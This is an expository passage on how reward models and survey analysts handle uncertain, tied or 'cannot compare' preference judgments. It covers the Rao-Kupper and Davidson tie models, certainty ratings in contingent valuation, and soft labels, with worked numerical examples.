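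All four methods assume that respondents follow the Bradley-Terry model, so none of them can reveal that the diners with the foreign menu are guessing. Given enough of the diners' answers, the separate networks would all settle on a gap near zero and agree closely. The estimated uncertainty would then be lowest on a question that every respondent found impossible, while it could be high on an easy question about an unusual topic. A developer needs this kind of estimate to decide where to collect more answers, but it doesn't show where the respondents were unsure.

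### What a known spread makes possible

If a spread were known to reflect one person's doubt, the clearest benefit would be that a system could calculate whether more information is worth getting. If two options have equal means and independent spreads of s, someone who learns both utilities before choosing gains about 0.56·s on average. For two dishes with spreads of 3, the gain is 1.7 units, so a translation of the menu is worth up to that much to a diner, while for two identical cartons of milk the gain is zero. The reward gap is zero in both cases, so the gap alone gives the system no reason to ask anything.

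This calculation depends on the scale, which comparisons don't determine. In the 59% example, learning both utilities is worth 1.2 units if the spreads are 3 but only 0.4 if they are 1. If inspecting the boiler costs 0.8 units, the system should recommend it only in the first case.

A system can also be cautious without knowing the scale if it ranks options by a low quantile of their utility instead of the mean. One such quantile is m − 2.33·s, the value that an option exceeds 99% of the time. Suppose repair has a mean of 1 and a spread of 3, while replacement has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Repair ranks higher by mean, but replacement ranks higher by this quantile, at −2.3 against −6.0 for repair. Multiplying all the means and spreads by a constant doesn't change that order.

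Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this rule on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model trained on both sets of instructions scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. Their mean-and-spread model did so for 30.5% when it ranked responses by the mean and 20.3% when it used the low quantile. With the version based on fixed utility levels, switching from the mean to the low quantile cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. When Fang and colleagues used their model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, a separate reward model gave higher scores to the responses picked using lower quantiles.

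Caution penalizes good options that are unfamiliar. A documentary with a high mean and a large spread would rank below a mediocre thriller.

A system could also ask the user a question before answering when the spread is large. Zhang and colleagues used a related model, which predicts the distribution of annotators' scores, to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots. In the top 50, they found 21 where annotators would probably disagree about whether the chatbot should comply, and 8 where the request was unclear.

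The right action still depends on where the spread comes from. If one person is unsure whether the heat exchanger has cracked, an inspection would resolve the doubt. If half the users want a cheap repair and half want a new boiler whatever the heat exchanger's condition, an inspection won't resolve the disagreement, and the system should ask this user which they prefer. When one person is unsure, the low quantile guards against that person's own worst outcomes, but when people disagree, it lets the 1% who most dislike a response decide how the system ranks it.

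## Letting respondents answer "equal" or "cannot compare"

A spread fitted to forced choices depends partly on guesses that respondents had no way to report as guesses. The obvious remedy is to offer more answer options. Many comparison tasks offer "equal" or "tie", and a few also offer "cannot compare".

The standard noise models do not account for these answers. With normal or Gumbel noise, the probability that A and B get exactly the same total is zero, so someone who always picks the higher total would never press "equal". A model of ties therefore needs a further assumption about when people press "equal". Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted any utility difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie. Reward-learning models mostly use two older assumptions from statistics.

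### Two models of a tie

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) assumed that people can't perceive small differences. They wrote of judges whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough", as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote them. In their model, the respondent picks an option only if its total is ahead by more than a threshold α, and otherwise answers "equal". The difference between two Gumbel noise terms follows the logistic distribution, so the threshold simply shifts the Bradley-Terry curve. With d = u(A) − u(B) and θ = exp(α),

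P(A) = σ(d − α)

P(B) = σ(−d − α)

P(equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = (θ² − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

If θ is 1, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns. If θ is 3, two equally good options tie half the time.

The threshold breaks Luce's rule. At θ = 3 and a utility difference of 1, the respondent picks A 4.4 times as often as B, while Luce's rule gives a ratio of 2.7. Roger Davidson (1970) kept Luce's ratio and added one requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities, √(P(A)·P(B)). Write ν for the constant of proportionality. The three probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

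P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + ν·√(exp(u(A))·exp(u(B))))

P(equal) = ν·√(exp(u(A))·exp(u(B))) / (the same denominator)

With ν = 2, equally good options again tie half the time. But ties become rare more slowly than under Rao and Kupper's model as the options move apart:

| Utility difference | "Equal", Rao-Kupper (θ = 3) | "Equal", Davidson (ν = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
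| 3 | 11% | 30% |
| 5 | 2% | 14% |

Many developers use neither model. Some count a tie as half a win for each side, which *CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents, calls the standard approximation. Others discard ties. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses. Each shortcut is accurate only under particular assumptions about what a tie is. If the respondents follow one of the two models above, fitting the plain Bradley-Terry model to their answers gives these gaps:

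| True difference | Rao-Kupper, ties split | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Davidson, ties split | Davidson, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 3.98 | 1.5 | 3 |

Dropping ties does not distort the estimated preferences under Davidson's model, because the ratio of A answers to B answers follows Luce's rule, but it exaggerates every preference under Rao and Kupper's model.

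### Training on ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied the Rao-Kupper model to language models. Training lowers a penalty that depends on the answer. If g is the reward gap, the penalty is

−log σ(g − α) when the answer is A

−log[ (θ² − 1) · σ(g − α) · σ(−g − α) ] when the answer is "equal"

The penalty for "equal" is lowest at a gap of zero, so ties pull the two rewards together. Choosing A pushes them apart more strongly than under the plain rule. At a gap of zero and θ = 3, the push is 0.75 instead of 0.5, because choosing A when "equal" was available is stronger evidence of a preference.

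The paper's main theorem concerns data collected without a tie button. If people follow the Rao-Kupper model but must choose, and settle perceived ties at random, the Bradley-Terry fit shrinks every gap, as in the "split" column above. The shrinkage can't exceed log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Strong preferences shrank much more with the earlier respondent who guesses half the time. People in the Rao-Kupper model guess only when the options seem close, which seldom happens when the difference is large, whereas someone who doesn't know the subject guesses whatever the size of the difference. A correction built on the theorem would leave most of the error from this second kind of guessing in place.

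Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the idea in a simulation with known rewards, where modelling the ties reduced the average error in the gaps by 0.02 to 0.04. On a dataset with no ties, a correction based on the theorem raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. Rescaling a gap doesn't change its sign, so this gain must come from how the altered rule weights the pairs during training. With a larger model, two language-model judges chose the corrected version's responses in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

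The test that used tie labels is harder to interpret. The language model Llama marked 847 pairs as tied and Qwen marked 3,553, out of more than 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The researchers then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats the reward gap as a constant times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of A over B. The tie-aware version's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the data and was largest when the data contained only ties. But DPO normally starts with every gap at zero, where the tie penalty is lowest, so a model trained only on ties would not change. Its better result suggests that no training is better than training on forced choices between near-equals, which supports discarding such choices as much as modelling them.

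Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation, and Chen and colleagues had none either. In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues treated the pair of translations with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure as a tie. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, made the results worse. Versions of DPO based on Rao-Kupper and Davidson could use the same pairs without this loss, and they stayed closer to the starting model. On new tied pairs, the gaps produced by ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. The average gap on clear pairs also fell, but only from 8.2 to 2.9.

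For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues had professional annotators mark 182,000 pairs of generated videos as "A wins", "ties" or "B wins", separately for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable reward gaps, while the Rao-Kupper model put the gaps near zero. Rao-Kupper training penalizes gaps between tied pairs, so this result doesn't show that the annotators saw the videos as equally good. The researchers set the Rao-Kupper tie parameter θ to 5 by hand, which implies that two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same value.

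### How people use a coin flip

*The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) tested how often people opt out of choosing when they can't tell which option is better. The options were lines on a screen, so the experimenters knew the right answer. In every pair, one line was 240 pixels long, about 11 cm, and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Participants could view only one line at a time, but they could switch between them as often as they liked. Pay rose with the length of the chosen line, from nothing for 210 pixels to $10 for 240. Two randomly chosen trials counted for payment.

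The 113 participants judged each of 12 pairs of lines five times with a forced choice and five times with a third option, which let the computer flip a coin for them. The experimenters told them that one line was always longer, so choosing the coin flip meant that a participant couldn't tell which one it was or didn't think the difference was worth the trouble, not that the lines were equal.

When participants had to choose between the pair of lines closest in length, they performed at chance, with 49.7% correct. When they could choose a coin flip instead, they did so in only 105 of 565 answers and named a line in the other 460. The stakes were low, since the longer line paid only 33 cents more, but most people who can't tell two options apart may still choose one when they have an "equal" button, and their guesses will look like preferences.

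Participants also used the coin flip inconsistently. In 518 cases, a participant used it at least once in five looks at the same pair, but in only 3 of those cases did they use it all five times. If each person had a fixed limit of perception and no noise, we would expect five coin flips or none. Duffy and Smith conclude that indifference is "both thick and random", meaning that it covers a range of differences and varies from one occasion to the next. Both tie models reproduce this because they apply the tie rule to a noisy comparison.

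The counts also allow a rough comparison of the two models. Davidson's ν is the number of coin flips divided by the geometric mean of the other two counts. The Rao-Kupper threshold can be calculated from the same three counts.

| Length difference | Forced choices correct | Longer / coin flip / shorter | Davidson's ν | Rao-Kupper's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 49.7% | 259 / 105 / 201 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
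| 9 pixels | 80.4% | 394 / 78 / 93 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 20 pixels | 96.5% | 522 / 34 / 9 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 30 pixels | 98.6% | 547 / 12 / 6 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The low ν in the last row is estimated from 12 coin flips and 6 wrong answers. If we treat the answers as independent, ν varies across all 12 pairs about as much as we would expect from sampling error around a single value of 0.41. Rao and Kupper's threshold stays between 0.34 and 0.40 for the nine closest pairs but is higher for the three easiest. With α fixed at 0.38, their model predicts about 22 coin flips for the 20-pixel pair. Davidson's model predicts 31. The actual number was 34. This slightly favours Davidson's model, although inattentive clicks on easy pairs could also explain the excess over Rao and Kupper's prediction.

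A model designed for ties can also fit answers from respondents who did not mean "equal", so a good fit is not evidence that respondents saw the two options as having the same value.

The experiment also gives some support to the assumption that people choose at random when forced to pick between options that seem equal to them. Across all pairs, forced choices were correct 76.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% when respondents could flip a coin instead and each flip counted as half correct. Respondents who flipped the coin would apparently have done little better by choosing.

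People differed in how often they used the button for reasons other than doubt. Twenty-one of the 113 participants never used it. On a ten-step scale of risk aversion, people who were one step more cautious flipped the coin almost one percentage point more often. Participants who thought the computer's coin tended to favour other people also used the button more, and those who did well on a short reasoning test used it somewhat less. Duffy and Smith add that they may have undercounted indifference, because people could randomise on their own by varying their choices, or overcounted it, because some people prefer a known 50% chance to the unknown odds of their own judgment.

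### What a draw between chatbots means

Draws are more common in chatbot comparisons. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, about 160,000 comparisons in total, and found that 30% to 40% were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues left out these updates, the ratings predicted later votes, including draws, more accurately, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference.

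How close the two models' ratings were hardly affected whether a comparison ended in a draw, and the question mattered more. A language model rated 3,000 user questions for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. Two models of very different ability can both answer an easy factual question correctly, such as what the capital of France is.

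This finding is sometimes a problem for ranking chatbots, but less often for a reward model, which scores responses. If both responses are correct and equally clear, a reward gap of zero is right for that pair even if one chatbot is better overall. The pattern also suggests that many of these draws reflect real equality. If voters mainly chose a draw because they didn't know which answer was better, we would expect more draws on hard questions, but Tang and colleagues found no significant increase. However, a language model rated the difficulty of the questions, and its ratings did not measure how hard the answers were to judge. For example, a voter could be unable to check the answer to a question about boilers that is easy for a chatbot.

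The rate of ties can depend on the quality of the two sides as well as how close they are. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) notes that draws in chess are more common between stronger players. Neither Rao and Kupper's model nor Davidson's can represent this, because both make the probability of a tie depend only on the difference between the two sides. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) lets the tie parameter vary from pair to pair, but limits the number of tie parameters to balance fit against complexity. If each pair in Davidson's model had its own unconstrained tie parameter ν, that parameter would fit the pair's ties exactly, and the fitted gap would be the same as if the ties had been deleted.

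Some recorded ties are judgments about quality rather than closeness. CoArena lets people judge both agents unacceptable. It stores this judgment under a separate label for that reason, but counts it as a tie in the ratings.

### When "equal" means "I don't know"

Suppose the 400 diners who can't read the menu are given an "equal" button and all press it. Every method that keeps their answers estimates a gap of zero. Counting ties as half-wins gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.2, the same as if the diners had guessed and split evenly. The Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3 narrows the interval to between −0.16 and 0.16, because it treats each "equal" as evidence that the dishes are close. Pressing "equal" is more honest than guessing, but under this model it produces a tighter interval around a wrong estimate.

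A respondent's answers can also reflect both doubt and preference. Suppose the respondent who can judge only half the time, and whose real judgments imply a gap of 2.94, now presses "equal" instead of guessing. In 400 answers, we expect 190 for A, 10 for B and 200 ties.

| Treatment of "equal" | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each option | 0.97 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 1.15 |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 1.94 |
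| Dropped | 2.94 |

Counting each tie as half a win for each option gives 0.97, the same as when the respondent guessed, so the new button does not improve the estimate. Only dropping the ties recovers this respondent's preference. But someone who follows the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1.88, and for whom A is better by 1.78, would also be expected to give 190 answers for A, 10 for B and 200 ties. For them, dropping the ties exaggerates the preference by about two-thirds.

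A developer can't tell from the counts which person gave the answers. The developer has to know whether "equal" meant "these are close" or "I can't judge", and the simplest way to find out is to offer respondents both answers.

### What happens to "cannot compare"

In an early and influential experiment, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors could choose the clip they preferred, and were told to press "tie" if both clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

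A tie got a label of one half for each clip, which pulled their predicted rewards closer together. Christiano and colleagues note that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they aren't too common. The algorithm left "can't tell" answers out of the database.

Under this treatment, diners who press "can't tell" don't add a false claim to the data that the two dishes are equally good. The treatment can also correct the relative values of two qualities. In the earlier example of correctness and tone, the fitted reward undervalued correctness because respondents couldn't check some of the facts. If they had declined to answer those questions, the easily checked pairs would have given the right values for both qualities, provided that correctness is worth the same when it is hard to check.

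But if those answers are dropped, the reward model still gives both dishes a score, and nothing in the data about this pair limits the gap between the scores. The scores will depend on what the network learned from other pairs, which may be easier ones of a different kind. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a pendulum had to stay upright, and they warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" cases where it had gone off the side of the screen. Those clips then affect the reward only through comparisons that people could judge. The contractors did have a rule for one such case, which was to prefer a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen to one that is out of sight.

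Deleted answers also can't guide the choice of the next question. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which these disagreed most. Deleting a "can't tell" answer leaves the disagreement unresolved, so the contractors are likely to be asked about pairs similar to ones they have already declined to judge.

Dropping ties causes a related problem. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for video, argues that learning only from wins and losses doesn't constrain how rewards vary among good samples. Training a video generator on such a reward then pushes it toward accidental peaks, where the reward is high but the video is no better. Training the reward model on real ties between good samples would flatten those peaks. "Cannot compare" answers shouldn't be used this way, because they aren't evidence that the samples are equally good.

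A developer could keep the "cannot compare" answers without letting them affect the gap by training a separate output to predict how often respondents will give them. If the gap for the boiler question is small, a low predicted rate would suggest that either response will do, while a high rate would be a reason to recommend an inspection or find an engineer to answer. The predicted rate will be too low if people avoid the button, as most of Duffy and Smith's participants did on the closest pair. Instructions can lower it further. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to minimise "can't tell" answers unless they were truly confused, which produces more labels per hour of work but leads contractors to guess in some cases where they are unsure.

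Even when respondents use the "cannot compare" button carefully, they may press it for different reasons. The diner presses it because they lack a translation, while the person choosing between an ageing parent and a music school may press it even though they know all the facts. Distinguishing these cases requires further questions.

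## Asking respondents how sure they are

A "cannot compare" button records doubt only as present or absent, and many unsure people never press it. A developer could instead let respondents choose and then ask how sure they are. Economists began doing this in the 1990s, in surveys on what people would pay for things with no market price, such as an unspoiled forest.

### A yes or no about a forest

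In these surveys, known as contingent valuation, each respondent reads about a plan, sees a price and says whether they would pay it. Different respondents see different prices, and the analyst fits a curve to the share who say yes at each price. The area under the curve is the average willingness to pay. In the standard model, each person knows what the plan is worth to them and says yes if that value exceeds the price.

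*Discrete Choice under Preference Uncertainty* (Li and Mattsson, 1995) dropped the assumption that people know how much they value what they are asked about. Respondents answered a yes/no question about preserving forests in northern Sweden, then rated their confidence in the answer. *Preference uncertainty in contingent valuation* (Akter, Bennett and Akhter, 2008) reports that Li and Mattsson treated people's ignorance of their own values as an extra error term and argued that leaving it out may bias the results. *Nonmarket Valuation under Preference Uncertainty* (Hanemann, Kristrom and Li, 1996) developed a related model that estimates the degree of uncertainty.

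One way to put a confidence rating into the likelihood is to read it as the probability that the answer is right. Let F be the share of people whose value exceeds the price, according to the fitted curve, and let c be the stated certainty. A "yes" then has the likelihood

c·F + (1 − c)·(1 − F)

Suppose one curve puts F at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.1. A fully certain "yes" has a likelihood of 0.9 under the first curve and 0.1 under the second, so it favours the first by nine to one. With 60% certainty, the likelihoods are 0.58 and 0.42, and the answer favours the first curve by only 1.4 to one. With 50% certainty, both likelihoods are 0.5, so the answer favours neither curve.

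### Changing the recorded answers

Many later studies simply changed the recorded answers according to the stated certainty and then fitted the standard model. Akter and colleagues describe several rules for doing this, and the table shows how four of these rules treat the same answers. The last column gives the effect on estimated willingness to pay in Loomis and Ekstrand's (1998) mail survey about protecting the Mexican spotted owl.

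| Rule | "Yes", 60% sure | "No", 60% sure | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.6 | 0.4 | +27% |
| Asymmetric | 0.6 | 0 | −29% |
| "Yes" counts only at 8 or more out of 10 | 0 | 0 | −54% |
| "Yes" counts only at 10 out of 10 | 0 | 0 | −86% |

The highest of these estimates is nine times the lowest, even though they all come from the same respondents and answers. In a survey of 344 people about forests in northern Sweden, the asymmetric rule lowered the estimate by 80% and the symmetric rule raised it by 197%.

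Under the symmetric rule, admitting doubt can make a forest look more valuable. Suppose 90% of people say yes at €10, 10% say yes at €1,000, and everyone is 80% sure. The symmetric rule lowers the share at €10 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, but raises the share at €1,000 to 26%. This flattens the curve and makes more people seem willing to pay very large sums. The asymmetric rule lowers both shares, to 72% and 8%, because it discounts doubtful acceptances and leaves doubtful refusals unchanged.

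Allowing for uncertainty usually made the estimates less precise in the studies that Akter and colleagues reviewed, although analysts had expected it to remove noise and make them more precise. The reviewers measured precision by dividing the width of the 95% interval by the mean, so a higher ratio means less precision. With numerical certainty scales, this ratio rose by 6% to 150% in most cases and fell in only two. Part of the increase is arithmetical, since a rule that cuts the mean by 86% raises the ratio unless the interval narrows by at least as much. But the models also usually fitted the recoded answers less well than the original ones.

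People often say they would pay and then don't. In several studies, counting only the more certain "yes" answers brought survey responses into line with actual payments. However, the cut-off that produced a match varied, from 10 out of 10 for donations to remove roads near the Grand Canyon to 8 for a wind-power programme and 7 and 6 in two studies of sign-ups for green electricity. An analyst with no record of real payments would not know which cut-off to use. A match also shows only that certainty ratings predict who will follow through, which could reflect commitment as much as knowledge of one's own values.

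### What a certainty rating measures

Numerical certainty ratings are useful only if respondents can judge their own certainty and use the scale in the same way. Akter and colleagues doubt both assumptions. They find it odd to assume that people who are unsure of their values are sure how unsure they are, and they cite evidence that some people habitually give high ratings and others low ones.

Respondents using a verbal scale may not agree on how "probably yes" differs from "maybe yes". The options offered also change the answers. In one survey, adding "not sure" lowered the share of "yes" answers from 38% to 32%. *Preference uncertainty in stated preference studies* (Akter and Bennett, 2013) compared verbal and numerical methods experimentally and also tested a composite scale, which explains each verbal label with a number and a graphic.

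The ratings also depend on more than how much people know. In the owl survey, people were more certain when the price was very low or very high than when it was in between, as we would expect if certainty partly reflects how far the price is from the person's value. People who already knew about the species or had visited the area were also more certain, which fits the idea that ratings measure knowledge. But in two other studies, certainty varied with people's attitudes to the scheme. People who liked a wind-power programme were more certain of their answers, and people who objected in principle to user fees on public land were more certain in rejecting them.

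In *Is stated preference certainty individual-specific?*, Swärdh asks whether some people call themselves certain whatever the question. A Dutch study described below suggests that this explains much of the variation. After controlling for measured characteristics of the person and the question, lasting differences between people accounted for about three-quarters of the remaining variance in uncertainty. A developer who weighted answers by stated confidence would therefore often favor people who tend to call themselves certain.

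### Letting certainty set the noise

Instead of rewriting the answers, an analyst can let the noise level depend on the rating. Lundhede, Olsen and colleagues (2009), in *Handling respondent uncertainty in choice experiments*, compared the two approaches. Recoding is especially awkward when a question has three or more options, because the analyst must guess which one the unsure respondent would otherwise have picked. In the scale-function approach, the recorded choice stays as it is, and β becomes a function of stated uncertainty, for instance

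β = exp(τ·C)

where C is the stated uncertainty and τ is a number to estimate. A negative τ means that less certain people choose more randomly.

In *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies*, Dekker, Hess and Brouwer (2016) used this formula in a survey on flood protection in the Netherlands. Each of 224 respondents made eight choices between two flood policies and the status quo. The policies differed in the probability of a flood, compensation for damage, evacuation time and extra tax. After each choice, respondents rated how certain they were on a five-step scale from "very certain" (0) to "very uncertain" (4).

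When Dekker and colleagues entered these ratings directly into the model, τ was −0.40, so each step toward uncertainty multiplied β by 0.67, and four steps multiplied it by 0.20. If a utility difference of 2 leads a very certain person to choose the better of two policies 88% of the time, a very uncertain person chooses it 60% of the time. Unsure respondents also chose the status quo more often. The model represents this by lowering the utility of both new policies by 0.44 with each step, so uncertainty here resembles a preference for the default as well as added noise.

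This approach has a circularity. When two policies have nearly equal utility, respondents find the choice hard and report less certainty. An analyst who then attributes the low certainty to a low β has mistaken the closeness of the options for noise. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of any doubt that affected the choice. Lundhede and colleagues dealt with this by predicting the ratings from other variables and using the predictions instead.

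Dekker and colleagues instead treated both the choice and the rating as effects of an unobserved variable, the respondent's uncertainty about that question. Their model has three parts:

- Uncertainty depends on characteristics of the person and the question, plus a term for the person and a random term.
- Higher uncertainty lowers β and makes the status quo more likely.
- The reported rating is the step on the scale that contains uncertainty plus a further random error.

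The analyst fits all three parts at once, so both the choices and the ratings inform the estimate of unobserved uncertainty. Someone who always ticks "certain" but chooses erratically can still get a high uncertainty estimate. In the fitted model, uncertainty was higher when the options were more evenly matched, as judged from choices in a separate sample, which supports the worry about closeness. Men, and people who found the policies credible, reported less uncertainty. Neither education nor having lived through a flood had a clear effect.

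For all this extra work, the estimates of value hardly moved:

| Model | Lower flood probability | 1% more compensation | One more hour to evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty ignored | €7.08 | €0.71 | €1.90 |
| Ratings used directly | €7.85 | €0.76 | €1.91 |
| Unobserved uncertainty | €7.68 | €0.74 | €1.87 |

The figures are what a typical household would pay per year. The standard deviation of each estimate in the first column is about €1.60, so differences of less than €1 could easily be due to chance. Dekker and colleagues still take the direction of the differences seriously because, when people choose the status quo because they are unsure, a model that ignores certainty overestimates their dislike of the tax. Adding the ratings to the choice model also decisively improved its fit.

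Dave, Toner and Chen (2023), in *Accounting for respondent's preference uncertainty in choice experiments*, treated each level of certainty as a separate answer to explain. They surveyed residents of Lisbon about flats that differed in traffic noise, view, sunlight and service charge. Some respondents used a single scale running from "definitely A" through "uncertain" to "definitely B", and others chose first and then said whether they were "absolutely certain" or "not so certain". One of the models groups "definitely A" with "definitely B", and "probably A" with "probably B", and allows the unexplained influences on answers in the same group to be correlated. They found significant correlation within these groups, which they attribute to features of the question. They used a second model to study doubt that comes from the respondents themselves. The approach needs no cut-off and discards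 no answers, but it relies on the analyst's assumption about which source of doubt each pattern represents.

### Asking for the probability itself

Another approach, which economists associate with Charles Manski, is to ask respondents how likely they would be to choose each option. In his interpretation, they are unsure because the scenario is incomplete. A commuter asked whether she would drive or take the bus next month doesn't know whether she will have a parcel to carry. If her uncertainty about such things follows the logistic distribution, an 80% chance of driving means that driving is better by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 on average. Her answer alone gives a finite estimate of the utility difference, whereas fitting the model to a single choice would push the estimate up without limit.

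*Elicited Choice Probability to Account for Uncertain Responses* (Bigazzi and Hassanpour, 2026) used this method with 1,169 participants in e-bike rebate programmes in British Columbia. The survey asked what they would have bought without the rebate and how they would have made recent trips without the e-bike. Respondents moved a slider for each alternative in steps of 20%.

Most respondents gave a positive probability to more than one alternative (59% for the purchase and 55% for the trips). The most likely alternative received about 77% on average, and in about a fifth of answers no alternative exceeded 50%. Bigazzi and Hassanpour then simulated an ordinary survey by keeping only each person's most likely alternative. The overall shares changed by at most 4.4 percentage points, which suggests that an ordinary question is good enough for estimating what a population will do. The simulation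 exaggerated the shares of alternatives that people were more certain about. It doesn't show whether people would have answered a real single-choice question in the same way.

The researchers told respondents that their slider probabilities should add up to 100%, but the average total was 115% for purchases and 120% for trips, so the researchers rescaled the answers. The sliders' 20% steps are also coarse. An answer of 60% against 40% implies a utility difference of 0.41, the next step, 80% against 20%, implies 1.39, and an answer of 100% implies an infinite difference.

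The wording of the boiler question is a further problem. A respondent might think there is a 60% chance that the advice to repair (A) is better, yet choose it every time, because 60% is more than 40%. They would answer 100% to "How likely are you to choose A?", which hides the doubt they would show by answering 60% to "How likely is it that A is better?"

### Labels between zero and one

In reward learning, the closest relative of the symmetric recoding rule is the *soft label*. The standard training rule gives "A over B" the label 1 and "B over A" the label 0. A soft label z can lie anywhere in between, and the penalty becomes

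−z·log σ(g) − (1 − z)·log(1 − σ(g))

where g is the reward gap. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use this penalty for graded answers such as "slightly better", and argue that current practice wastes such answers. They report that the developers of Llama 3 asked annotators to distinguish four strengths of preference, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

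Verbal ratings must be converted to numbers before they can be used in the penalty. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators in advance what each rating means. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think the first response is better. Its label would then be 0.75, and the penalty would be lowest at a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

Their theory assumes that the labels for any pair average out to the share of the population who prefer the first response. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied widely, but the average was within a pound of the actual weight.

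Under this assumption, finer labels make training data more informative. Suppose 80% of the population prefer response A. If annotators can answer only 1 or 0, the labels have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If they can also answer "same", scored as 0.5, the assumption holds if, for example, 60% answer "better" and 40% answer "same". The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06, so 100 of these labels estimate the share who prefer A as precisely as 267 ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels lower a standard measure of a model's capacity to fit noise. In their experiments, finer labels also made reward models more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Including a certain proportion of ties improved accuracy too.

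The assumption is about what the population thinks, so it doesn't require anyone to know which response is better. If most people can't judge boiler advice, the share who prefer A may be near one half, and perfect labels would reproduce that share. The proposed definition also requires annotators to predict other people's opinions. A heating engineer who knows that A is right, but expects most readers to prefer B's confident tone, would have to answer "slightly worse".

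### A small gap or a weak answer

Suppose a respondent chooses A and reports being 60% sure. With 0.6 as a soft label, the penalty is lowest at a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This treats the answer as a claim that A is slightly better.

We could instead treat the response as an ordinary answer and use the same 60% to lower its weight. The penalty is then −w·log σ(g), where w might be 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so that an answer given with 50% confidence has no weight and one given with 100% confidence has full weight. The table shows the penalties for different reward gaps.

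| Reward gap in favour of A | Soft label of 0.6 | Weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.85 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.01 |

The soft label penalises a gap of 3 in favour of A much more than a gap of 0.41, even though the respondent chose A. The low-weight answer is mild evidence against a gap in favour of B and barely distinguishes a small gap in favour of A from a large one.

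At 50% certainty, the first method gives a soft label of 0.5, which is how Christiano and colleagues treated "tie", and the second gives zero weight, which is how they treated "can't tell". The soft label is right for the shopper with two identical cartons of milk but wrong for the diner who can't read the menu, and the zero weight is right for the diner but wrong for the shopper.

Most real data lie between these extremes, where the choice of method can matter a great deal. For example, two groups of 100 respondents might each compare responses A and B. In the first group, ten are heating engineers who are certain of their answers, and nine of them choose A. The other 90 are laypeople who are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, so 54 choose A and 36 choose B. The engineers' answers imply a gap of log(9/1) = 2.2. In the second group, everyone understands both responses and finds them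 close, with A better by 0.41. All of them choose A and report 60%, by which they mean that they would choose A 60% of the time.

| Use of the stated certainty | Engineers and laypeople | Everyone finds A slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.53 | no limit |
| Soft label | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Weight of 0.2 when 60% sure | 0.88 | no limit |
| Probability that the answer is right | 2.3 | no limit |

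Soft labels recover the small difference in the second group exactly, while every other method fails because nobody chose B. In the first group, soft labels do worse than ignoring certainty. The laypeople's mistakes have already brought their choices close to an even split, and softening each answer brings the labels even closer. Their labels average 0.52 although 60% of them chose A, which violates Liu and colleagues' assumption.

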